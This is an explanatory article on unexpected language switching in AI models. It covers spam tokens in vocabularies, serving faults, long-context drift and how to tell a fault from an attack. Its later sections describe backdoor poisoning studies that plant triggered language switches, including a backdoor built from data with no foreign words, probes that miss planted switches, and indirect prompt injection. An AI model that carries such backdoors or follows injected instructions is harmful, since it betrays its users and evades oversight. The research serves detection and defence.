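A stranger kind of foreign text, mostly phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography websites, appeared in OpenAI's products in 2026. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) dates the first forum report to 27 January. The user, Ryan_Rosztoczy1, had noticed the phrases when Codex was using its file-editing tool.

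#### What the logs contain

The most detailed log in that thread comes from a Japanese-speaking user of GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February. Writing in Japanese, the agent proposed a series of tests and asked whether the plan was acceptable. The message should have ended there, but it continued with a run of plus and hash signs, the word "assistant", the name of the tool that runs commands, an Armenian word, a Chinese phrase about winning the lottery every day, and the word "json". A well-formed command to print the date followed. The software recorded all of this as part of the final answer and marked the task as complete, so the command apparently reached the user as text and never ran.

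The Armenian word means "commentary". In another log from the thread, the English word "Commentary" appears just before a tool name, and a later word combines the Telugu for "commentary" with the English ending "-ary". All three look like versions of the same internal label. If so, the Japanese user's log contains the parts of a tool call in a sensible order, with one label translated into Armenian and a gambling phrase inserted before the format label "json".

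Other models produced the same pattern. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer describes a chat agent built on GPT-5.2-chat-latest that should have called a tool named create_hypothesis. Instead, it wrote the tool's name, followed by Chinese gambling brands and some Thai, and then repeated the name until the developer restarted the server. The developer had not enabled web search and found no foreign text in the system prompt. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes a similar failure in GPT-5.4, with a tool for updating insurance records. The insurance type and the insurer's name still appeared in almost valid JSON, among Chinese and Thai phrases.

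In several of these cases, the model had chosen a tool and prepared plausible arguments, but the call was malformed, so the tool did not run. This can still be serious for the user. The insurance developer already had customers using the product when the tools stopped executing.

Gambling text also appeared where no tool call was visible. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes scheduled tasks that finished normally but whose reports ended with what looked like internal scheduling data, followed by gambling words. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in its titles?"), from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿), reports that from mid-August 2026 users also found such phrases in ChatGPT's automatic conversation titles. The phrases had become noticeably rarer by September, but on 16 October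 Pinheiro received a notification in which three stray Chinese characters preceded the normal Portuguese text.

#### Where the text seems to break down

The title examples suggest that the fault starts when a model should stop or move to the next part of a format. Models mark these points with control tokens, which the software interprets and normally hides from the user. In the ifanr article, one complete Chinese title was followed by the same plus and hash signs as in the Japanese user's log. Another was followed by a Kannada word for "picture" and then, in English, by what looked like the model's reasoning about the title's length limit. ifanr infers that the model failed to produce the control token that ends a title and had to keep writing.

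The same explanation would fit the tool calls, because the junk often appears between the parts of a call, where a control token might belong. It doesn't explain why the control token was missing. The software may have blocked the token by mistake, which would be a real case of the masking example, or the model may have given it too little probability, which would be a training fault. The token probabilities would show which happened, but none of the published logs contains them.

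The developer with the GPT-5.2 agent could no longer reproduce the failure after removing two settings, one that capped tool calls at zero and another that prevented parallel calls. This suggests that the software may have been at fault, and a cap of zero might well interfere with an agent that is supposed to call a tool. But the developer did not report how many times they tried with and without the settings, and an intermittent fault can seem to disappear after any change. The developers who saw the problem in GPT-5.4 did not have parallel calls active either.

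The length of the episode suggests that the cause was more likely in the models. Anthropic rolled back its faulty configuration after eight days, and OpenAI expected to fix the Codex bug within days of its report, but the gambling phrases persisted for more than eight months across several models and products. 爱范儿 also reports that the phrases nearly disappeared from answers and reasoning traces as OpenAI updated its models.

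OpenAI has not published a cause. Its support team acknowledged the problem on 24 July 2026 (25 July in Beijing) and expected a future model update to resolve it. A model update would be a natural fix for a training fault, but developers sometimes also train a model to cope with awkward software.

#### Users' explanations

Forum users proposed three main explanations: polluted training data, a security breach and covert advertising. The only evidence for a breach was that the text looked alarming, and the developer who suggested one found no sign of unauthorised access to their own account.

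The advertising theory, which arose because OpenAI was known to be testing advertisements at the time, does not fit the logs well. An advertiser would gain little by showing a Japanese programmer a broken Chinese phrase, with no link, inside a failed command. A Chinese user in the thread said that online lotteries are illegal in mainland China and that their operators flood the internet with such phrases to attract customers. This makes spam a much more likely origin for the words, and leads to the theory of polluted data.

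### Spam tokens in the vocabulary

The theory has some support, but the best-documented pollution is in the vocabulary of tokens, which developers build before they train the model. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Long sequences rarely recur exactly in ordinary Chinese text, but spam sites repeat the same slogans thousands of times, so a whole slogan can become one token.

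In May 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary, Princeton doctoral student Tianle Cai found that many of its longest Chinese tokens came from gambling, pornography and other spam. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that Cai took this as a sign that OpenAI had not cleaned the Chinese data properly. The vocabularies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not have this problem.

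*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) studied these tokens systematically, using a language model fine-tuned to label each Chinese token based on its literal meaning and web search results for it. According to Pinheiro, the paper found that more than 23% of the tokens with over two Chinese characters in the GPT vocabulary related to pornography or online gambling. According to ifanr, it also found that 96 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens related to gambling, pornography or pirated films.

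These figures describe a list of tokens and do not mean that 23% of the Chinese training text was spam. The researchers tried to estimate how much of the text was spam from the tokens, but they could not check their estimate without access to OpenAI's data.

Single-token slogans make the output look more deliberate than it is. A model has to choose many suitable tokens in a row to write an ordinary Chinese sentence, but one bad choice of a spam token prints a whole advertising phrase. The phrase in the Japanese user's log ends with the Chinese for "cannot", which makes little sense in an advertisement but might be expected in a fragment that the tokenizer merged because it was frequent.

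It is less clear why a failing model would output these tokens rather than other rare ones. 爱范儿 suggests that OpenAI removed most spam before training the model itself, so the model rarely saw the tokens and treats them as interchangeable noise. On this account, when the model outputs noise, it often outputs spam because the vocabulary contains so many spam tokens. The outlet notes that ChatGPT answers incoherently when asked to repeat or explain some of them, which suggests that the model learned little about them. But training normally lowers the probability of a token that is never the right answer. Something would still have to raise the probability of spam tokens when the model fails, and no published experiment shows what.

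The vocabulary also cannot be the whole cause. It dates from 2024, but the reports of gambling text in tool calls began in 2026. It does not explain the Armenian and Telugu words for "commentary", which are unrelated to gambling. At most, the spam tokens explain why so much of the junk is gambling text once something else has gone wrong.

Sources disagree about whether other companies' models have the same problem. A commenter in the thread about scheduled tasks says that Gemini and other models do, while 爱范儿 writes that models with clean vocabularies have never had it, but neither provides data.

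### How to identify a serving fault

#### Timing

A serving fault often starts and stops abruptly while the model stays the same. To find one, an operator can plot the daily switch rate for one model version and mark every change to the servers, the sampling code and the tool formats. Suppose a product sends 10,000 comparable responses a day and normally switches language in 0.5% of them. It should have about 50 switches a day, with a standard deviation of about 7 if switches occur independently. A day with 100 switches is very unlikely to be chance, and the operator can start by checking the changes deployed just before it.

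The change that coincides with the rise may only have exposed an older fault. In Anthropic's case, the approximate method was already faulty when engineers removed the workaround that hid the problem. Rolling back the change can therefore stop the symptom without revealing its cause.

Customers rarely have a list of deployments, and public status pages are a poor substitute. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved bugs, but not the one that caused the Thai and Chinese characters. Anthropic had rolled that one back a week earlier but did not describe it publicly until 17 September. Customers can still record when the switches began and whether they had changed anything themselves. The developer with the insurance tool reported that the failures had started the previous week, although they had changed nothing.

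#### Clustering by hardware or software version

If a fault affects only some machines, an overall average will dilute it. For example, if one of five equal groups of servers has a switch rate of 1% and the others have 0.1%, the overall rate is only 0.28%. Comparing the groups' rates makes the fault obvious. Complaint counts can't replace these rates, because a group that handles more traffic or serves more vocal users will generate more complaints even if it works properly.

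The Codex team built its investigation around such comparisons. According to Tibo, a new feedback command let engineers trace a problematic conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and trained models to predict whether users would keep using the product, based on factors such as the server cluster, operating system and software version. It found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and removed those machines. To narrow down the possible causes, it also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off).

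When language switches cluster by user, they can wrongly suggest that the users' prompts are the cause. In Anthropic's routing error, a conversation that had once gone to the wrong server was likely to return to it, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none, even if their prompts were similar. Starting a new session is a better test for this kind of fault than retrying in the old one.

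#### Replaying the prompt elsewhere

When several hosts offer the same model, sending the same prompts to another host can help customers tell a serving fault from a habit learned in training. In late August 2025, for example, the corruption that put Thai characters in Claude's answers did not occur on Amazon's cloud service. A habit from training, such as Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to answer certain English prompts in Russian, would appear on any host.

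As with rare language mixing, a few clean replays do little to rule out a fault. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were running.

An operator with access to the model can avoid this problem by giving a trusted copy the exact tokens that preceded the switch, instead of rerunning the prompt, and reading off the probability of the foreign token. In the masking example, the trusted copy would give the Korean word 3%, while the faulty system gave it 60%. A gap this large means the software changed the probabilities. If the trusted copy also ranks the Korean word first, the cause is either in the model or in the preceding text.

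For this test, the operator has to save the original token IDs, because converting the visible answer back into tokens would restore the usual splits and could erase the fault. The Codex team compared the raw tokens its system had sent to the model over several months and found two extra newlines around the description of the tools. Further analysis indicated that the newlines did not affect performance, but the team would probably have missed them if it had compared only the visible conversations.

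## Whether a switch shows failure in a long context

When foreign text appears late in a long session, people often suspect that the model loses track of its instructions, or of the state of its task, as its context window fills. The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. In the forum thread that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 started about gambling phrases in Codex, another user reported that "Chinese only appeared when the context window was long."

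The claim is that the chance of a switch at each new token rises with the amount of text before it. Finding more switches in long sessions doesn't establish this, because they would contain more even if the model never got worse.

### More tokens, more chances

The hazard at a token is the probability of a switch there, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard has a constant value h, the chance of at least one switch in n tokens is:

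P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

At a constant hazard of one switch per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer has a 0.2% chance of containing a switch and a 200,000-token session has an 18% chance. The long session is about 90 times as likely to contain a switch, even though the model has not degraded. The table compares this with a hazard that rises steadily from one to five per million tokens over 200,000 tokens.

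| Tokens written so far | Constant hazard: a switch so far | Constant hazard: a switch in the next 2,000 tokens | Rising hazard: a switch so far | Rising hazard: a switch in the next 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 200,000 | 18.1% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 1.0% |

The share of sessions with at least one switch climbs as sessions get longer, whether the chance of a switch in each answer stays constant or rises. The next answer is more likely to contain a switch than earlier ones only if that chance rises.

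In this formula, n counts the tokens that the model writes, not those it reads. An agent that reads 150,000 tokens of source code and writes 5,000 has had only 5,000 chances to switch. In the Codex user's log, the window held about 38,000 of a possible 258,400 tokens, or 15%, when the Chinese appeared, so the context was not especially long. The agent had written 18,610 tokens over the whole session. Since the gambling phrases clustered around tool calls, a constant risk per tool call would also produce them mostly in longer sessions.

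### What a fair test must measure

A fair test compares the hazard of switching at different context lengths. At each length, the hazard is the number of first switches divided by the number of tokens written before any switch. Only the first switch in each session counts, because one foreign word can lead to others. When switches are rare, the test needs a lot of text. For example, if the hazard doubles from one to two per million tokens, an operator with 20 million tokens from short contexts and 20 million from long ones would expect 20 switches in the short contexts and 40 in the long ones. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

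Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this kind of analysis to a different failure. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one. They modelled the hazard for agent i at step t as:

log( hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t)) ) = αₜ + Xᵢβ

αₜ is the baseline risk at step t, Xᵢ describes the experimental conditions and β contains their effects. A study of language switches could replace the steps with bands of context length. In the 84,540 runs, about 18% of agents eventually took the small reward, including 6% who did so at the start. The average risk at each later step was therefore about 0.6%. Total failures kept growing even though the risk per step dropped sharply after the start.

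Difficulty also has to stay constant, because hard tasks make sessions longer and can cause switches by themselves. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) told models to reason and answer in one of eight languages on mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. One 7-billion-parameter model kept to Telugu in 99.2% of its reasoning traces at the easiest level but only 11.7% at the next. A graph of switching against length would show a steep rise, although difficulty may have caused it. A better design puts varying amounts of harmless text, all in the expected language, before the same request.

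### How a full context could raise the hazard

#### A distant instruction

An instruction such as "answer only in French" could lose influence as more text follows it. If a model paid equal attention to every token, a 20-token instruction would receive 2% of its attention after 1,000 further tokens, and 0.02% after 100,000. Trained models do not spread attention equally, but *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) reports a similar decline in small ones. Xiang put the same text after two different prompts and measured how much the model's activations still differed. In most layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^−α after t tokens, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At an α of 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to a quarter. The measurements covered at most 2,048 tokens.

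The prompt's language remained easier to detect after this fading than its other properties. Xiang let two models continue freely and trained a simple classifier to tell from the new text which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, in phrasing or in genre, but it identified the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy. Each new token depends on recent text already in that language, so a long English conversation keeps the model in English even if the original instruction has faded.

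The instruction matters more when it conflicts with the recent text. Xiang gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the French instruction and had the user write in English for eight turns. The share of French fell from 90% in the first reply to between 81% and 87% in later replies. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction seemed to help, but an increase that grew with the length of the context worked no better than a constant one of the same average strength. This suggests the instruction had too little weight from the start. The evidence is weak because there were only 32 conversations per condition.

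Models do follow other kinds of instruction less reliably over many turns. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, models followed their constraints less often as the conversation went on, even when the only constraint came in the first turn. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. A language instruction may weaken in the same way, but unlike a word limit, for example, it is reinforced by the surrounding text.

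#### Foreign text in documents and tool output

Agents and search tools fill the context with text that nobody has checked for language. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) tested the effect of such text by changing only the language of the passages that a model received with a question. When the question, instructions and examples were in Chinese, 92.0% of answers were in Chinese if the passages were also in Chinese, but only 68.4% were if the passages were in English. Drift often began partway through the reasoning.

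Most of the wrong-language answers were in English, even when the passages were in Arabic or Russian. Passages in other languages were least likely to cause a switch when the answer was meant to be in English, so this mechanism seems a poor explanation for Korean in an English session. However, *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found the opposite in one model. When the passage was in another language, the model answered 30.8% of English questions correctly but in the wrong language, compared with 6% to 12% for questions in nine other languages. The two studies used different models and prompts. Li, Xu and Xie included four worked examples in the expected language, which may have helped keep English answers in English.

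Drift occurred in both studies without a long context. A single foreign-language passage can be enough to cause it, and so can the user's own wording. *OLA* (2026) describes replies to mixed Korean and English questions in which Chinese or Cyrillic text appeared mid-response while the meaning stayed intact. A long session gives foreign-language text more opportunities to enter the context, so an investigator should record both the length of the context and how much of this text it contains.

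#### One foreign token after another

When Xiang had a small Qwen model continue text freely, between 4 and 11 of every 32 continuations changed language, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language. Since one foreign word makes more foreign text more likely, a stray word early in a session could raise the risk of a switch in every later turn. This would explain why switches cluster and persist, but not why the first one happened.

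### Language inertia in longer conversations

A model can keep using the established language even after the user switches to another. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, only the user's last message changed language. The table shows how often each model followed the user back to English, by conversation length.

| Model | 3–5 turns | 7–9 turns | 11–19 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.2% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
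| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4% | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.1% | 54.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.9% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

A longer history made Gemini 3 Pro more likely to continue in the language already in use, which is the opposite of a spontaneous switch. In a conversation entirely in English, the same tendency should make a switch less likely as the conversation grows. Kim and colleagues also ran all 182 conversations entirely in English, and none of the five models answered in another language. The judge checked only the main language of each reply, so it would have missed a stray word in another language.

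Models can also fail to follow a language instruction in a short conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely returned to English after three to five turns. When Kim and colleagues added an explicit instruction to reply in the language of the latest message, its average rate of doing so went from 7.7% to 7.1%.

Tests of agents on long tasks seem to support the claim better. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on agent tasks in 23 languages and failed a whole session for a single passage in the wrong language. Between 89% and 99% of sessions passed on a varied set of autonomous tasks, but only 57.5% to 90.0% passed on long planning tasks. Part of this gap could arise because longer tasks give the agents more chances to fail. The position of the switches also suggests a cause unrelated to length. In 13 of 20 planning responses that the researchers inspected by hand, the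 agent put an English sentence such as "Let me compile a travel plan now" just before a block in a required format. The researchers suspect that the models learned these prefaces in training.

### Whether accuracy falls with the language

If switches were a symptom of a failing model, sessions with a switch should contain more task errors than comparable sessions without one. Several studies measured both language and accuracy, but none reported that comparison.

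Kim and colleagues compared average accuracy across conditions and concluded that changing language did not impair performance. Gemini 3 Pro answered in the wrong language about a quarter of the time when users returned to English, but its accuracy stayed between 70% and 71% in every condition. GPT-5 nearly always chose the right language, yet it had the largest drop in accuracy on the return to English, from 58.7% in conversations entirely in another language to 52.5%. Accuracy varied by up to three points between repeated runs.

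In Kuang and colleagues' planning tasks, the model with the most language errors was nearly twice as successful as the one with the fewest. Qwen-3.7-Max solved 41.6% of tasks and used the right language throughout 57.5% of sessions, while GPT-5.6-Terra solved 22.5% and used the right language throughout 90.0%. Models differ in many ways, so this comparison does not rule out a link between language errors and failure within one model's sessions.

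In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) used 168 runs of customer-service agents to compare the share of turns in the right language with robustness, meaning how reliably an agent repeated its successes. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no association and 1 means the same order on both measures. Each run covered a whole set of tasks, so switches and errors could still be linked within individual sessions.

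Accuracy sometimes rises when a model switches to the wrong language. Shafique and Marchisio found that one model's accuracy in Swahili rose from 4.5% on the easiest problems to 35.7% on harder ones, while the share of its traces in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9%. They attribute the improvement to the model shifting to a language it handles better, much like the language mixing that reinforcement learning produces in reasoning traces.

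Scoring can also make a language error look like a loss of competence. Li, Xu and Xie measured the word overlap between each answer and a Chinese reference answer. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 0.182 with English passages and 0.211 with Arabic ones. After they translated the wrong-language answers into Chinese, the scores rose to 0.263 and 0.258. The original score was lower with English passages than with Arabic ones because the metric was comparing English words with Chinese ones.

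Long conversations do lower performance in other ways. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an average drop of 39% when a task was specified over several turns instead of one. Tibo reports that Codex's accuracy fell as a session went through more compactions, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary alone. Codex was also switching languages mid-sentence at the same time, but the Codex team traced that to a different cause, the sampling bug.

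### The fresh-context test

A user can check whether the context contributed to a particular switch by replaying the last turn without most of what came before it:

1. Save the session as it stood just before the switch. If compaction has already happened, save the summary that the model received.
2. Prepare a short version with the last request, any language instruction, and only the facts or files needed to answer.
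3. Run the full and short versions about 20 times each, alternating between them and using a new session each time, because a serving fault can affect one session and not another.
4. Count the replies that switch language, and separately count those with wrong answers.

If the model switches language in 8 of 20 replies to the full version and in none of 20 to the short version, a difference that large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

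| Full context | Short context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches often | Switches rarely | Something in the longer context contributes |
| Switches often | Switches often | The request itself, a habit of the model, or a continuing fault |
| Switches rarely | Switches rarely | A rare event, or a fault that has since ended |

The first result could be due to either length or content. To tell which, the user can replace any foreign text in the full version with the same amount of text in the expected language. If the switches stop, the foreign text was probably the cause. If they continue, the user can repeat the language instruction just before the last request. Fewer switches would then suggest that the original instruction had too little influence.

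Loss of state needs a separate check. The user can ask about something that appears only early in the session, such as which file the agent must not change. If the model gives the right answer, even in the wrong language, it still has access to that part of the context.

Operators can do this on a larger scale. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how coding agents' manner changes over time, branched 57 long Claude Code and Codex sessions at several points, including before and after compaction, and asked questions unrelated to the work. Asking the same question at each point and recording the language of the reply would show whether switching becomes more common over a session.

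As with the other replay tests, clean results are weak evidence when the switch is rare, so an operator has to estimate the hazard from many sessions.

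## Whether a switch is evidence of an attack

The fresh-context test can show that something in the context contributed to a switch, but not that someone put it there on purpose. An attacker could change a model's output language, for example, by planting a backdoor in its training data, hiding instructions in material it reads, or tampering with the system that runs it. But a switch by itself is very weak evidence of an attack.

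### Three ways to cause a switch

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples in which a trigger, such as a particular phrase, precedes the unwanted behaviour. The model works normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor.

Prompt injection needs no access to the training data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes its indirect form, in which an attacker puts instructions in outside material, such as a web page, that a model reads while working for an innocent user. The attack succeeds if the model follows the instructions, although their source has no authority over it. The model might switch languages because the instructions require it, or simply because they are written in another language. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, lists multilingual text among attackers'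 strategies for getting past filters.

Tampering with the serving system requires access to the computers or accounts that run the model. An intruder could replace the model's parameters, alter the code that selects tokens, or add instructions to every prompt. The output might look the same as that of an ordinary serving fault, so an operator would have to look for signs of the intrusion itself, for example by checking whether the deployed files match the approved versions and who last changed them.

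### Backdoors that change the language

Researchers have planted several backdoors whose only effect is to switch the model's output to another language. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used one in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to test whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data or only a certain number of documents.

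In their best-known experiment, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish, rather than switch languages, after the trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers tested a backdoor that switches from English to German on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took a copy from halfway through its original training and continued training it on data that included poisoned text. The number of poisoned samples again mattered much more than their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. But the figure of 250 does not apply to this backdoor. When they poisoned whole batches of training data in a related experiment, the backdoor became reliable after four batches, or about 4,000 samples.

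Fine-tuning took far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on a total of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples of English questions and answers. They poisoned some of the examples by putting the trigger after the question and giving the answer in German. For each total, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German on more than 80% of questions with the trigger.

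#### Why researchers choose this behaviour

Researchers can measure a language-switching backdoor throughout training, because an English text that suddenly continues in German is abnormal at every stage. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would be a more realistic test, but researchers can measure it only after training the model to refuse, since a model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful passage anyway. Souly and colleagues add that a switch is easy to score objectively, and that the score depends little on how capable the model is.

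The behaviour also does no harm. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that training a model on harmful triggers can worsen its behaviour even when the triggers are absent.

Researchers choose language switching for backdoor studies because it is convenient, so its popularity there doesn't show how often real attackers would use it. In its summary of the 2025 study, Anthropic describes them as simple backdoors for "low-stakes behaviors".

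#### Whether a planted switch lasts

Souly and colleagues tried to remove their backdoors by training the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This cut the rate of triggered switches almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 or more such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. The defenders in this test knew that the unwanted behaviour was German output. A developer who did not know this would have no reason to choose those examples.

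A planted switch can also survive a long training run. *Gaperon* (2025) presents three open English-French models in which the developers planted two harmless triggers, one for French and one for German. They scattered 25,600 samples for each trigger through trillions of tokens of training text, and the models saw each sample only once. In tests on 1,000 documents, the triggers worked between 89.6% of the time (German, smallest model) and 99.3% of the time (French, largest model).

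*Apertus* (2025) describes a much smaller dose in another open model. Its developers wrote 50 conversations in which the assistant replies in German to an English question that contains a trigger. They included each one twice to test whether so few examples could have an effect that lasts through the later stages of training.

#### A backdoor with no foreign text in the training data

In all these studies, the poisoned examples contain the language that the model learns to switch to. A developer could therefore find many of these examples by searching for English prompts with non-English responses, which would also reveal malformed training pairs. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor that this search would miss.

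Researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the prompts with other names or no name.

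Clarke and colleagues suggest that the harmless examples provide a contrast. If every example has both the number task and the name, training cannot separate their effects and tends to link German to the task. When the data also includes the same task without any tendency towards German, only the name can explain the difference.

A developer who tested the suspicious examples alone would therefore have concluded that they were safe. This method of passing on a trait works only if the model that writes the examples and the model that learns from them start from the same parameters.

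### Whether a planted switch looks different inside the model

A planted language switch relies partly on the same attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, as a normal one, so it may not leave a distinctive trace in the model's activations. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared triggered and ordinary language changes in the Gaperon models. They ranked attention heads by how much each contributed to the output language. Between three and six of the top ten heads for a trigger were also in the top ten for ordinary text in that language, whereas almost no overlap would be expected by chance.

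Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French from English in the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but after the French trigger they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the end. Corrupting the activation at the last token in any layer stopped the switch, so the trigger's signal was present throughout.

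In the Claude Opus 4.6 case, by contrast, signs of the eventual language appeared in the activations long before the reply. It is too early to use this contrast as a test for attacks, because the two investigations used different models and tools, and Kulumba and colleagues trained their probes on only 30 pairs of sentences. Their result does show that a monitor looking for French in the middle layers could miss a planted switch to French.

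Developers may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight planted backdoors in small models, including switches to French and German. They trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing backdoors that changed text to upper or lower case. Removing a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence barely affected the French one, and the same amount of training on clean text had no effect. A developer could in principle plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it to try to suppress unknown ones. But the study covered only backdoors that researchers had planted, with known triggers.

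### Known incidents

None of the incidents described so far has turned out to be an attack. Those that companies have explained had ordinary causes: incorrect results from graphics chips in ChatGPT in 2024, misconfigured servers at Anthropic in 2025, and a bug in constrained sampling in Codex later that year. Malformed training pairs, which amount to accidental poisoning, probably caused Claude Opus 4.6's foreign-language replies. OpenAI has not explained the gambling phrases in its products, but users who suspected a breach had no evidence beyond the text.

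These incidents show that ordinary faults can produce language switches that look alarming. However, they are not a representative sample of all switches, because companies may be more willing to describe a software bug than a security breach, and unnoticed attacks go unreported.

### How likely an attack is after a switch

Bayes' rule combines how common attacks are with how often attacks and ordinary causes lead to a switch. Let C mean that an attack is affecting a session, and S that the session contains a language switch. Then:

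P(C | S) = P(S | C) P(C) / [P(S | C) P(C) + P(S | not C) P(not C)]

The following numbers are assumptions for illustration:

- An attack affects 1 in 100,000 sessions.
- 5% of those attacks cause a language switch.
- 0.2% of all other sessions switch for ordinary reasons.

The probability of an attack, given a switch, is then:

0.05 × 0.00001 / (0.05 × 0.00001 + 0.002 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00025

About 1 in 4,000 sessions with a switch would be under attack. In two million sessions, attacks would affect 20 and cause a switch in one of them, while about 4,000 unaffected sessions would also contain a switch. A switch therefore makes an attack 25 times as likely as before, but an ordinary cause remains far more probable because so few sessions are attacked.

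An operator can measure the ordinary switch rate fairly well, but has to guess how many sessions are attacked and how often an attack causes a switch. If the ordinary rate were 0.01% instead of 0.2%, about 1 in 200 switches would come from an attack. The result would be about the same if the ordinary rate stayed at 0.2% but every attack caused a switch. For a product that attackers target heavily, with 1 in 1,000 sessions affected and the other numbers at their original values, it would be about 1 in 41.

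The 5% represents the share of all attacks that cause a switch, and most attacks may have nothing to do with language. The success rates of nearly 100% from the Gaperon models can't replace it, because they measure how often a backdoor designed to change the language does so when someone uses its trigger.

### Facts that make an attack more likely

With further evidence, the new odds of an attack equal the old odds multiplied by how often that evidence accompanies a switch caused by an attack and divided by how often it accompanies an ordinary switch. The percentages in this table are also assumptions.

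| Evidence found with the switch | Attacks that cause a switch | Ordinary switches | Factor | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1 in 4,000 |
| Foreign text in a document just read | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1 in 1,300 |
| A particular phrase causes the switch | 20% | 0.4% | 50 | 1 in 80 |
| An unrequested action that would help an outsider | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 1 in 11 |
| Foreign text and such an action | 24% | 0.02% | 1,200 | 1 in 4 |

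The last row assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when there is an attack and when there is not. In an injection, the same document may supply both, which would make the combination stronger evidence than the row shows.

#### Foreign text in a document

A switch to a foreign language adds little evidence of an attack because harmless documents also change the output language. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a Llama model answered 15.9% of English questions correctly but in the wrong language after it read a foreign passage. The other model in the study did so about twice as often, and neither case involved an attack. If a product reads foreign documents all day, a switch may barely change the odds of an attack.

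The content of the text matters more than its language. A Korean product manual is ordinary, but an instruction in Korean for an AI agent to ignore its user is strong evidence of an attempted attack. An investigator who does not read Korean should have a person, or a separate model without access to tools, translate the passage.

#### A switch tied to a phrase

To test a suspected trigger, an investigator can add it to 20 unrelated prompts, then replace it with similar phrases as a control. Lasnier and colleagues used ten invented triggers per language as controls, each with as many tokens as the real one. At an ordinary switch rate of 0.2%, two or more switches in 20 prompts would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. If the suspected phrase causes switches and the similar phrases don't, the model has probably learned to treat it as a trigger.

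This would still not prove that anyone planted the trigger deliberately, since malformed training pairs can have a similar effect. The trigger in Clarke and colleagues' experiment was a common first name, and a developer could in principle create such a link by accident when mixing data from differently configured models.

#### An unrequested action

An unrequested action is the most serious of these signs because it can do harm whatever language the model uses. Whether it suggests an attack depends on what the action would do. The stray command in the Japanese user's Codex log would only have printed the date, so a faulty tool call is a better explanation than an attack. Sending private files to an unfamiliar address or changing who can access an account would be much harder to explain as a fault.

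### Attackers who want to stay hidden

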